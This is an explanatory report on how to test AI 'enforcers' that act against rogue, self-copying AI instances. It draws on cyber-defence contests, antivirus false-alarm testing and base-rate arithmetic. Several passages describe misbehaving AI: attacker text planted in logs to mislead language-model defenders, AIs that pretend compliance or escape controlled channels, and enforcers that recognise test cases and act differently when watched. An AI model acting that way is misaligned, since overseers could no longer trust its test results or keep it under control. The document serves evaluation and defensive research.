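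A simple reward that only penalised disruption of the operational server produced the worst CAGE 2 defenders, with 2.77 compromised machines on average. As a defender improves, these disruptions become rare, so it has little left to learn from. A developer who penalised an enforcer only for catastrophic mistakes could run into the same problem. Whatever reward the developer chooses, testers should judge the enforcer partly on measures not used in its training.

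### Scoring against one published attacker

TTCP scored every CAGE 4 entry against a single attacker whose program was public, so entrants could train against it as long as they liked. Rice and colleagues built a variant that has the same moves but chooses them with different probabilities. It takes control of machines faster, returns more often to those it already controls, and spends more time disrupting them. Against this variant, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

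Some of this drop reflects a more destructive attacker, which would lower any defender's score, but KEEP could also have responded much better. When Rice and colleagues added a rule that used perfect information about which machines the attacker held to restore them, the score improved by about 625 points. More than half the loss was therefore avoidable in principle, though no real defender would have that information.

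KEEP also faced eight attack programs from a different research project. It did better against seven of them than against the published attacker, with a best score of −99, so a score against a single attacker can understate a defender's performance as well as overstate it.

Testing against several attackers helps, because which defender scores better can depend on the attacker. CAGE 2 had three. One had the network's layout and headed straight for the operational server, another explored methodically, and the third did nothing, to test whether the defender could recognise that there was no threat. Kiely and colleagues report that in 100-step games, one defender lost about 11 points to the attacker that had the layout and about 19 to the explorer, while a rival lost about 14 and 17.

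When entrants know all the attackers in advance, they can train defenders for those particular attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the winner of the first CAGE challenge trained one policy against each of two known attackers and a third policy to choose between them. That approach may not help against an unfamiliar attacker. People testing an AI enforcer could keep some of their planted rogues secret until the final test and report the scores against these separately.

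### Language models in charge

The CAGE defenders above are small, specially trained programs. An AI enforcer is more likely to be a large language model. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) puts language models in control of CAGE 4's blue agents.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models as defenders in a different kind of simulated break-in. The attacker, also a language model, sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The defender has 15 steps to read logs and emails, and it can isolate machines, block web domains or reset user accounts. Each model faced 40 attacks.

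| Model | Attacks in which it acted | Attacks with at least one wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of attacks in which it acted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 2.61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 2.37 |

All four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets, taking slightly more than four wrong actions for every ten right ones. Barnes concluded that the models lacked restraint rather than skill at detection. He singled out Sonnet 4.5 as showing some restraint because it made mistakes in the fewest attacks.

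That praise seems too generous. All 40 cases contained a real attack, and Sonnet 4.5 left 15 of them uncontained. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek 3.2 to hit something innocent. Including some cases with no attack would have helped distinguish restraint from passivity.

The reward also favoured models that acted freely. Barnes gave a point for each correct action and took away half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit, but set no penalty for failing to contain the attack. Sonnet 4.5 took wrong actions in the fewest cases and got the lowest reward. Barnes warned against using the reward alone to decide whether a model is ready for real work.

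The attackers in Barnes's test also left text in emails and logs to trick the defender into acting on false information. Crude commands rarely worked, but text tailored to the situation succeeded in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. Rogue instances could do the same to an enforcer that reads their logs.

Newer tests have found both missed attacks and false alarms, although they used records of finished attacks. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disks of ten compromised machines, along with security alerts. The models reliably found what the alerts pointed to but struggled with intrusions that triggered no alerts, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine. Models in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) often mistook harmless activity for an attack, apparently because they overreacted to unusual names and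 large volumes of activity.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair security flaws in real software. The systems had to act on what they found, though they faced no live attacker. In the scored final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of widely used programs. A system could earn up to 2 points for proving it had found a flaw, which it did by submitting an input that triggered the flaw, usually by crashing the program. It could earn up to 6 points for a working patch.

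The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These combined figures are an upper limit on what any one system achieved. Carney, the contest's manager, first reported 70 planted flaws and rates of 77% and 61% in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the detection rate by nine percentage points even though the systems had found no additional flaws.

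*SoK*, a review of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes an accuracy multiplier that the organisers used to discourage guessing. They multiply a system's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that are accurate. A system that is right 90% of the time loses almost nothing. At 50% it loses about 6% of its points, and at 40% about 13%. Some submissions, such as a second valid proof of the same flaw, count as neutral and don't affect *r*.

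Even this mild penalty determined which team finished second. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits had about 220. But only 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, so it lost 16.3 points, finished third, and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

The formula would be far too lenient for an AI enforcer, because a wrongful shutdown can destroy somebody's work, while a bad bug report mainly wastes a programmer's time. An enforcer that shut down nine rogues and ten innocent instances would have an accuracy of 9 in 19 but still keep 92% of its points.

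The contest included a few innocent controls. The organisers sent out 13 reports of supposed flaws, five of them false, and asked the systems to judge which were real. The winning system, from Team Atlanta, wrongly accepted two of the false ones. Five controls are too few to measure a wrongful-action rate with any precision.

Checking whether an action worked was also difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI patching tools and had people review the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing the underlying flaw, and others broke features that the automatic tests didn't cover. An enforcer could similarly kill a rogue instance's visible process but overlook a scheduled task that restarts it. Testers should check later whether the rogue is still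 gone and whether everyone else's work still runs.

### When the defender finds something real that nobody planted

The software in DARPA's contest also had flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA initially counted 18 that the systems had discovered, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Eight of the challenges had no planted flaws and existed only to test whether the systems would find real ones. Scoring strictly against a list of planted flaws would have counted all the unplanted ones the systems found as false alarms.

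DARPA (2025) announced months before the final that real flaws would count towards the score and that it would report them to the software's maintainers. It could score these flaws without an answer key because anyone could run the submitted input and see whether the program failed.

A test of AI enforcers should also give credit for acting against rogues that testers didn't plant, or it will reward enforcers for reporting only what looks planted. But testers need to be careful about which scores this credit changes. Suppose an enforcer acts against 90 of 100 planted rogues and ten other instances. If testers count all ten as mistakes, its precision is 90%. If reviewers find that six of the ten were rogue, its precision rises to 96%, but the share of planted rogues it acted against is still 90%.

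The enforcer's catch rate should stay at 90 out of 100. Adding the six unplanted rogues it found to both numbers would give 96 out of 106, but this assumes there were no others, and the enforcer may have missed some. Testers should report the six separately. If they run several enforcers on the same traffic, they can also combine the confirmed discoveries into one list and check which ones each enforcer missed. DARPA's organisers did something similar with patches, testing each one against the crash inputs from every team. The combined list still leaves out any rogue that all the enforcers missed.

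Reviewers may need to try repeatedly to reproduce a discovery before they call it false. One of DARPA's planted flaws crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tested their own inputs only once and discarded valid proofs. A rogue instance's behaviour may be even harder to reproduce, since an agent may never do the same thing twice. The enforcer should therefore save the instance's logs and, where possible, freeze it instead of deleting it.

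Some cases will still be unclear even then. Testers could score these as neutral, as DARPA did with duplicate proofs, but only if the enforcer preserved the evidence. Otherwise an enforcer could avoid blame for its mistakes by deleting every instance it acted against. Testers should therefore count an unexplained deletion as a wrongful action.

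## How should wrongful actions count against catches?

Which of two enforcers is better depends not only on their catch rates and wrongful-action rates, but also on how rare rogues are and how much worse it is to miss a rogue than to act against an innocent instance. Anyone who combines the two rates into a single score has to decide how heavily to penalize each mistake, as TTCP did when it deducted a point from CAGE 4 defenders for every restore.

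### Two enforcers and 10,000 instances

Precision is the share of an enforcer's actions that hit a real rogue. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful-action rate, then

precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*).

The top of the fraction is the share of all instances that the enforcer rightly acts against, and the bottom is the share that it acts against, rightly or wrongly.

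Expected cost adds up the mistakes at their prices. If each miss costs *M* and each wrongful hit costs *H*, an enforcer watching *N* instances has an expected cost of

*N* × [*b*(1 − *c*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*wH*].

The units can be dollars, hours of lost work or points, because only the ratio of *M* to *H* affects which enforcer is cheaper.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 instances are rogue. Enforcer A catches 95% of the rogue instances and wrongly acts against 5% of the innocent ones, rates similar to those of the best auditors in the MALT retest. Enforcer B catches 80% and wrongly acts against 0.5%.

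| | Enforcer A | Enforcer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rogues caught, of 50 | 47.5 | 40 |
| Rogues missed | 2.5 | 10 |
| Innocents wrongly hit, of 9,950 | about 498 | about 50 |
| Precision | 9% | 45% |

Choosing A over B avoids 7.5 misses and adds about 448 wrongful hits. A is better only if a miss is more than about 60 times as bad as a wrongful hit (448 ÷ 7.5). If only five of the 10,000 instances were rogue, a miss would have to be more than about 600 times as bad.

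Two extreme policies belong in the comparison as well: running no enforcer, and shutting down everything.

| Cost of a miss, in wrongful hits | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | No enforcer |
| 1.2 to 60 | Enforcer B |
| 60 to about 3,800 | Enforcer A |
| Above 3,800 | Shut down all 10,000 instances |

### Why a half-rogue test picks the wrong winner

Testers often plant equal numbers of rogue and innocent instances, as in StepShield's main test. With 100 of each, A would judge 190 of the 200 cases correctly and B about 180, so A would score higher. Among the 10,000 instances, however, A makes about 500 mistakes and B about 60. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, A is better only when more than 23% of instances are rogue.

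An even split measures both rates efficiently. The error comes from adding up the mistakes as if half of all real instances were rogue. Testers should put the two measured rates into the formulas with a realistic base rate, or a range of base rates if nobody knows the true one.

A high share of rogues may also change how an enforcer behaves. AMTSO, a standards body for antivirus testing, warns in its *Guidelines to False Positive Testing* (2016) that some products switch to a more "paranoid" mode once they detect malware. An enforcer that has just seen 50 rogues might likewise be harsher than usual on the next innocent instance.

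Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated the base-rate problem in computer security with a small office network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector notices every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms will be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 innocent records, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson thought people would ignore them.

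A lower catch rate reduces precision much less than a higher false-alarm rate does. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, cutting the catch rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from about 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times too high for this imaginary office.

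### The trade-off curve

Developers can usually make an enforcer stricter or more lenient by changing how much evidence it needs before it acts. If they try many settings and plot the catch rate against the wrongful-action rate, they get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at zero for both rates, where the enforcer never acts, and ends at 100% for both, where it acts against every instance. A better enforcer's curve rises more steeply at the start.

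Axelsson points out that a tester can also reach any point on the straight line between two settings by choosing between them at random. If A handled a random half of the instances and B the rest, together they would catch 87.5% of rogues and wrongly hit 2.75% of innocents. A third enforcer that wrongly hit 2.75% but caught only 85% would be worse than this mix, even though neither A nor B alone beats it on both rates.

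The best point on the curve depends on the base rate and on how much harm a miss does compared with a wrongful action. Moving from B to A raises the catch rate by 15 percentage points and the wrongful-action rate by 4.5, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. Because there are 199 innocents for every rogue, the move is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 60 wrongful actions (199 ÷ 3.3), the same ratio as before. The curve flattens towards the right, so each further catch comes with more wrongful actions than the last.

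Gathering more evidence can sometimes do better than any point on the curve. If A had to reach the same verdict twice before it acted, and the two verdicts were independent, it would catch about 45 of the 50 rogues and wrongly hit about 25 innocents, which beats B on both counts. Real verdicts would not be independent, because an innocent instance that looks odd once will probably look odd again. Waiting also gives a rogue more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long to wait before responding, given that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

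### How antivirus laboratories count false alarms

An antivirus program can catch nearly all malware by blocking every program it doesn't recognise. According to *Spotlight on security*, by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, this is why a serious test must also include harmless files. The laboratory has run false-alarm checks in its public tests since August 2008. It collects clean files from ordinary users' computers, partly through repair shops, and from magazine discs and download sites. Some vendors would prefer a set of only well-known, digitally signed programs that they have already approved. A company that supplied the innocent controls for a test of its own enforcer would also be tempted to choose easy cases.

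*Test Modules under Windows* describes how AV-TEST, a German laboratory, checks antivirus programs for false alarms. The laboratory visits several hundred popular websites, scans harmless files in hundreds of thousands of test cases, and installs and uses common software to see whether the program interferes. It excludes borderline files, such as password-recovery tools, so that every alarm it counts is clearly a mistake. This makes the ground truth more reliable, but it also removes the harmless files that a program is most likely to flag by mistake.

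Borderline cases matter more for AI enforcers. AMTSO gives the example of a remote-access program, which is legitimate if the computer's owner installed it and unwanted if malware did. The AI equivalent is an agent that a company has authorised to attack its own systems. Only this authorisation distinguishes it from a rogue, so testers should plant some agents like this and give the enforcer a way to check their authorisation.

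The laboratories combine catches and false alarms differently. AV-Comparatives uses a grid. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 products on 10,000 malware samples and a set of clean files. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection, missing two samples each, but their 19 false alarms reduced them to the second-highest award. Fortect missed five samples but raised ten false alarms, and received the highest award. All three use the same detection engine, so the engine alone can't explain the difference. Fortect would have lost its top award with one more false alarm, because the grid's limit is ten. Such cut-offs are easy to understand but can make a trivial difference look important.

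SE Labs, a British laboratory, adds up points instead. Its *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) describes tests of products on 100 threats and 100 legitimate programs and websites. Malwarebytes stopped 99 threats, blocked three legitimate items and scored 1,019 points. Scanguard ranked higher, with 1,025 points, after stopping 94 threats and blocking nothing legitimate.

Malwarebytes lost 52 points for its three wrongful blocks, or about 17 each. Scanguard lost 46 more points than Malwarebytes on the threats, mostly for five extra misses, or about nine each. SE Labs in effect treated a wrongful block as roughly twice as bad as a miss. It says its protection weights are a matter of opinion and invites readers to apply their own to the raw results.

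A reader who did so would find that Malwarebytes is better on this set of cases if a miss is more than three-fifths as bad as a wrongful block. But the test has as many threats as legitimate items. A user who meets 1,000 legitimate items for every threat should prefer Malwarebytes only if a miss is more than 600 times as bad as a wrongful block. The choice of base rate changes this threshold a thousandfold, far more than any likely disagreement about points would.

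Virus Bulletin sets separate limits for missed malware and false alarms, so a product cannot offset more of one with fewer of the other. *VB100 for vendors* requires a product to detect at least 75% of malicious files and raise false alarms on no more than 0.05% of clean ones. Version 1.4 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* also graded detection from D to A+, but a product that exceeded the false-alarm limit failed regardless of its detection rate. Enforcers A and B would both clear the detection requirement easily but fail, because A's wrongful-action rate is 100 times the false-alarm limit and B's is ten times.

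An enforcer that barely met both limits would catch about 37 or 38 of the 50 rogues and wrongly hit five innocents. B would be better than this enforcer only if a miss were more than about 18 times as bad as a wrongful hit. For business products, AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) sets a stricter limit, requiring at least 90% protection against malware and no false alarms on common business software.

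### Some wrongful actions are worse than others

In April 2010, an antivirus company released an update that mistook a Windows system file for malware. Affected computers restarted repeatedly, as AV-Comparatives recalls. Another article in the *Spotlight on security* series explains that the harm in such cases comes from what the security software does to the misjudged file. A wrong verdict that is only logged does little damage.

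AMTSO recommends weighting false alarms by how critical the file is, how many people use it, and how easily they can recover it. Having to download a file again is a nuisance, but losing the only copy of a document is permanent. For an AI enforcer, testers could set separate penalties for wrongly flagging an instance, pausing it, cutting off its access, and deleting it. They could increase the penalty if the instance was doing something urgent or had unsaved work.

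These weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose that enforcer A only pauses instances, that B deletes them, and that deleting an innocent instance counts as 20 times as harmful as pausing one. A's 498 wrongful pauses then count as about half as much harm as B's 50 wrongful deletions. A also misses fewer rogues, so if a pause stops a rogue as well as a deletion does, A ranks above B however little weight a miss gets.

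Testing laboratories disagree about whether to weight false alarms by the popularity of the blocked software. SE Labs does so because blocking Microsoft Word affects far more people than blocking an obscure toolbar. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) reports how widely each misjudged file is used, but the laboratory doesn't base its ratings on this alone. It argues that a faulty rule that blocks a rare program today could block a popular one tomorrow. Both approaches are reasonable, because SE Labs' weights estimate the damage from these particular mistakes, while AV-Comparatives' count is a better guide to how error-prone the product is. Testers of AI enforcers can publish the number of wrongful actions of each kind next to the weighted total.

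An average can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose an enforcer wrongly acts against 50 of 10,000 innocent controls, or 0.5%. If 9,000 of the controls work in English and 18 of those are among the 50, the rate for English is 0.2%. The other 32 come from the 1,000 controls that work in other languages, a rate of 3.2%, or 16 times as high. For a similar reason, AMTSO recommends grouping false alarms by the country where a program originated. Testers could group controls by language, customer, type of task and the company that made the model, and report the worst group's rate along with the average. A random sample of 100 controls would include only about ten that work in languages other than English, so testers would need to plant more of them.

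An enforcer's accusations are less reliable in a group with fewer rogue instances, even if its wrongful-action rate stays the same. If 2% of one group's instances are rogue and 0.2% of another's, an innocent instance runs the same risk in either group, but about 77% of enforcer B's actions are correct in the first group and only 24% in the second. Reviewers should know this before they assume that an accusation is probably right.

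### What counts as one case

A self-copying rogue can distort the catch rate because its copies are so alike. Suppose testers plant 20 lineages, where a lineage is an original and all its copies. Nineteen consist of a single instance and one has grown to 81. An enforcer that recognises only the big lineage catches 81 of 100 instances but only one lineage in 20. AV-Comparatives groups variants in its malware test so that many near-copies of one program don't dominate the results.

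Counting each lineage as one case requires a rule for when the enforcer has caught it. Removing 80 of 81 copies leaves a rogue that can start again. If an enforcer has an independent 95% chance of catching each copy, it has less than a 2% chance of removing all 81 in one sweep. Testers could count a lineage as caught if no copies remain at the end of the test, and separately report how many copies it made before then.

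Testers should count both an enforcer's errors of judgement and the losses they cause. If an enforcer deletes 50 identical innocent copies for the same mistaken reason, testers should count one error when estimating how often such errors occur. AV-Comparatives similarly counts several false alarms on the same application as one. But if the copies were working for 50 different people, testers should count all 50 losses when estimating the harm.

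Testers must also decide how much data a detector has to examine before they can say it has missed something, which Axelsson calls the unit of analysis problem. A wrongful-action rate of 0.5% per message is much worse than 0.5% per instance. At the per-message rate, an innocent instance that sends 200 messages has a 63% chance of being hit at least once, if the errors are independent. Testers should therefore score the enforcer over an instance's whole run, especially if a single flag is enough to get the instance shut down.

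### How many innocent controls are enough?

An enforcer that acts against none of its innocent controls could still have a wrongful-action rate well above zero. If the true rate is *w*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *w*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *w* gives the upper 95% bound on the rate, which is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Innocent controls, none wrongly hit | Upper 95% bound on the rate | Wrongful hits among 9,950 innocents at that bound |
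|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | about 50 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | about 5 |

With only 100 controls, enforcer B would have a 61% chance of a perfect record. Eight of the products SE Labs tested had perfect records on 100 legitimate items, but this is consistent with false-alarm rates of up to 3%. A sample of that size is too small to show that a product meets Virus Bulletin's limit of 0.05%.

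The same bound applies to catches. An enforcer that catches all 50 planted rogues could still be missing about 6%.

When an enforcer wrongly hits some controls, testers should carry the uncertainty in its error rate through to the final figures. Suppose B wrongly hits five of 1,000 controls. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.16% to 1.16%, or between 16 and 116 wrongful hits among the 9,950 innocents. With 40 rogues caught, its precision could be from 26% to 71%, before allowing for uncertainty in the catch rate or the base rate. Because innocents are so numerous in the field, adding varied controls often reduces this uncertainty more than adding rogues does.

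### When penalties reward pretending

The cost formula treats each wrongful hit as a one-off loss. If developers copy the AIs that survive enforcement and drop those that don't, wrongful hits can also change which kinds of AI become common. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of AI populations under human control.

In their model, people judge each AI and reduce the number of copies made of any that they judge to be self-directed, meaning that it uses its resources only to replicate itself. A penalty of 0.3 removes 30% of its copies, and a penalty of 1 removes them all. There are four types of AI:

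- Self-directed AIs serve only their own replication and risk the penalty.
- Compliant AIs help people, which uses up some of the resources they could have spent on replication.
- Display AIs are self-directed but pay to look compliant.
- Escape AIs pay to replicate outside the channels that people control.

Evaluators misjudge compliant and openly self-directed AIs at the same rate. If that rate is 10%, they penalise 10% of compliant AIs and fail to penalise 10% of openly self-directed ones. They never penalise the display or escape types.

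Let *p* be the penalty, *e* the error rate, *a* the share of its growth that an AI gives up by complying, and *d* the share it gives up by display or escape, whichever is cheaper. Relative to an AI that bears no costs or penalties, a self-directed AI grows by a factor of 1 − (1 − *e*)*p*, a compliant one by (1 − *a*)(1 − *ep*), and the cheaper of the two evasive types by 1 − *d*. Compliant AIs outgrow all the others only if

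*a* ÷ (1 − 2*e* + *ae*) < *p* < (*d* − *a*) ÷ (*e*(1 − *a*)).

A penalty below the lower limit is too weak to deter self-direction. If the penalty is above the upper limit, the occasional wrongful penalty hurts compliant AIs so much that they would do better by pretending or escaping.

Lo and Zhao give an example in which compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and the evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Compliance has the highest growth factor only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. The table shows the growth factors for compliance, display and escape at three penalties.

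| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

At a penalty of 0.9, openly self-directed AIs nearly vanish, but display AIs outgrow compliant ones by about 4% in each cycle of training and deployment, so the ratio of compliant to display AIs halves roughly every 19 cycles. The penalty would look successful because few AIs would be openly self-directed, even as the population got worse.

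Reducing errors helps more here than adjusting the penalty. With an error rate of 5% and the other numbers unchanged, compliance is the better choice at any penalty above about 0.11, including complete removal. With an error rate of 30%, no penalty makes compliance the better choice. The upper limit on the penalty depends only on how often evaluators penalise compliant AIs, so an enforcer that deletes whatever it flags has the most reason to keep its wrongful-action rate low.

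This result depends on several assumptions. Each AI belongs to a fixed type that it passes on, and none of them plans or changes its behaviour in response to the penalty. The result also assumes no shared failures and no rewards for good behaviour, although both appear elsewhere in the paper. Compliance must burden an AI less than pretending or escaping does, or no penalty can make compliance prevail. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because many of the quantities are hard to estimate.

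The most important assumption is probably that evaluators never penalise display AIs but wrongly penalise one compliant AI in ten. If they caught even one display AI in 20, compliance would be the better strategy in this example at every penalty above the lower limit. Testers can plant rogues that imitate compliant instances and measure whether the enforcer acts against them more often than against the innocent controls. If it doesn't, harsher penalties will mostly harm honest instances.

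### The dispute over weights

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. AMTSO asks whether antivirus users would agree, since they keep asking for better protection, which tends to bring more false alarms. If a miss counts a tenth as much as a wrongful action, as Blackstone's ratio implies, then running neither enforcer on the 10,000 instances gives the lowest weighted total of errors.

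People who mainly fear a replicator would set the ratio very high because an escaped rogue, unlike an escaped burglar, can multiply. A rogue that doubles every round becomes 64 rogues after six rounds. They would consider even a ratio of 60 too low and would accept several hundred interrupted tasks to stop one more replicator.

Doubling alone is not enough reason to prefer A. An enforcer that removes more than half the rogues each round will shrink the outbreak, as the earlier example showed, and B removes 80%. The case for A is much stronger if a rogue can copy itself to servers that the enforcer can't reach, because there may be no second chance to catch it. But even then, the weight given to a miss must have a limit. By the same arithmetic, anyone who considers one miss worse than about 3,800 wrongful hits should want to shut down all 10,000 instances.

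The opposing fear is that counting wrongful hits lightly gives an enforcer permission to harm innocent instances, even when there are no rogues to catch. With no rogues among the 10,000 instances, A would still hit about 500 innocents in every sweep. Attackers could exploit this permission by planting evidence against instances they wanted removed, and a rogue enforcer could pass off deliberate attacks as mistakes. In Lo and Zhao's model, wrongful penalties may also make honest AIs rarer.

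People with this fear may reject any single score that combines catches and wrongful actions, since enough catches can then outweigh any number of wrongful actions. A fixed limit on the rate of wrongful actions, like Virus Bulletin's, prevents that but still allows more victims as the population grows. With a limit of 0.05%, an enforcer watching a million innocent instances could wrongly delete 500 of them and still pass.

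The two sides disagree less about particular actions. Fear of a replicator is mostly a reason to act fast on thin evidence, while fear of the enforcer is mostly a reason to forbid irreversible harm. An enforcer could pause instances on A's evidence and leave deletion to human reviewers. In the example, reviewers would have to examine 545 paused instances after each sweep, which would take about 91 hours at ten minutes each. About 498 of those instances would be innocent and would stay paused until reviewed.

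## Can enforcers learn to recognise the test cases?

Enforcers A and B were easy to compare because each had one catch rate and one wrongful-action rate. An enforcer that can tell planted instances from real ones may have different rates in tests than in ordinary work, and its test rates can be very poor estimates of its ordinary ones.

An enforcer can come to treat tests differently from real cases for three reasons. It may learn about the test because someone tells it deliberately or details leak. It may notice signs of artificiality, such as a server with no history or a user who never makes typos. Or developers may keep whichever variants score best and end up with one that reacts to those signs without having any concept of a test or intending to deceive.

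### How recognition inflates a score

Suppose an enforcer recognises half of the planted rogues as tests. It catches 98% of those and 70% of the rest, so it scores 84%. If it never mistakes a real rogue for a test, it catches only 70% of the real ones. It then misses 30 in every 100, almost twice the 16 expected from the test.

If an enforcer recognises a share *q* of the plants, and catches a share *t* of those and a share *f* of everything else, its score is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. Its catch rate in the field is *f*, so the score exceeds that rate by *q*(*t* − *f*), which here is half of 28 points, or 14.

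Testers see only the enforcer's measured error rate, but if they can estimate *q*, the share of plants it recognised, they can put an upper limit on its error rate in the field. In the worst case, the enforcer made all its errors on plants it did not recognise, and its error rate in the field is the measured rate divided by 1 − *q*. If it recognised half the plants, a measured miss rate of 16% could mean a true miss rate of up to 32%.

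| Share of planted rogues recognised | Score | Catch rate in the field | Highest miss rate in the field that fits the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 84% | 70% | 32% |
| 80% | 92% | 70% | 38% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% | 48% |

A modestly inflated test score can make a growing outbreak look like a shrinking one. Suppose rogues double each round, and an enforcer recognises half the planted rogues as tests. It catches 80% of those and 40% of the rest, so it scores 60%. At that rate, the rogue population would shrink by a fifth each round, but the enforcer would catch only 40% of real rogues, so the population would grow by a fifth.

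An enforcer might also be more careful with innocent instances only when it thinks it is being watched. Suppose it recognises 90% of the innocent controls and acts against 0.1% of those, but against 3% of all other innocent instances. Its measured wrongful-action rate would be about 0.4%. Among 10,000 instances with 50 rogues, testers who measured a catch rate of 84% would expect about 39 wrongful actions, and would expect 52% of all actions to hit rogues. In the field, where the catch rate is 70%, the enforcer would take about 300 wrongful actions, and only about one in ten of its actions would hit a rogue.

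An enforcer can also make the reverse error and mistake a real rogue for a test. If it ignores ten of 100 real rogues because it thinks they are tests, and catches 70% of the other 90, it catches 63. Such an enforcer might also ignore the plants it recognises. If it recognised half of them and caught 70% of the rest, it would score only 35%, and testers would probably conclude that it was bad at detection when its real fault was treating tests as unimportant. A rogue could exploit this fault by writing in its logs that it was taking part in a test. Testers can check whether this would work by planting a rogue that falsely makes that claim.

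### Selection without deceit

Suppose developers are choosing between two variants of an enforcer. The first catches 75% of rogues, both real and planted. The second catches 70% of real rogues, but half of the planted ones contain a file name that the testers keep reusing, and it catches 98% of those and 70% of the rest. The second variant therefore scores 84% on the test, and the developers choose it even though it catches fewer real rogues. It has only learned to associate the file name with rogues, which it can do without any concept of a test.

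Repeated selection makes this worse. If developers copied the two variants in proportion to their scores, the ratio of worse to better would grow by 12% each round. If the worse variant started at 1% of the population, it would be in the majority after 41 rounds.

A model can keep such a habit without mentioning tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) more often in settings that looked like evaluations. They then removed every mention of evaluation they could detect from one model's reasoning. It still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in evaluation-like settings, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. The researchers trained this difference in deliberately, so their study doesn't show how often selection produces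 one by accident. But it suggests that testers shouldn't be very reassured when an enforcer's reasoning never mentions a test.

### Forewarned guards

Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, defended the site against four mock attacks on 26 June 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), an inspection report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had influenced their actions, but the inspectors considered the results tainted and unreliable.

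Several current and former guards alleged that the cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They told the inspectors that managers had revealed beforehand which building and wall the mock attackers would target, and whether to expect a diversion. They said guards had also tampered with the laser gear that registers simulated gunshots, by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing Vaseline on the sensors. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to confirm it, and two employees accused of involvement denied leaking anything, so the older leaks remain allegations, unlike the well-established one in 2003.

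An implausibly good result exposed the 2003 leak. If the guards had lost one of the four attacks, the manager might not have noticed anything. An enforcer that scored 84% instead of 70% would be even less likely to raise suspicion.

The company that supplied the guards had also helped to plan the tests, and the inspectors wanted the two jobs separated more strictly. A developer that writes the test cases for its own enforcer also needs to keep that work separate from building the enforcer.

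In 2012, another leak at Y-12 came through people who were supposed to check the test. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), inspectors sent a written test of the guards' knowledge, with answers, to a few "Trusted Agents" for comment. The site's operating contractor forwarded it to the guard company, where officers passed it round as study material. An inspector happened to find a copy in a patrol vehicle the night before the test.

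An AI enforcer that can search a company's messages and code for signs of rogue activity can also find the testers' plans and list of planted instances, even if nobody forwards them. Testers should keep these on systems that the enforcer can't read.

### Virus scanners and diesel cars

In 2015, the laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew certifications from two Chinese antivirus companies. The accusation of submitting special versions for testing fits only one of them, Qihoo 360, though people sometimes remember it as applying to both.

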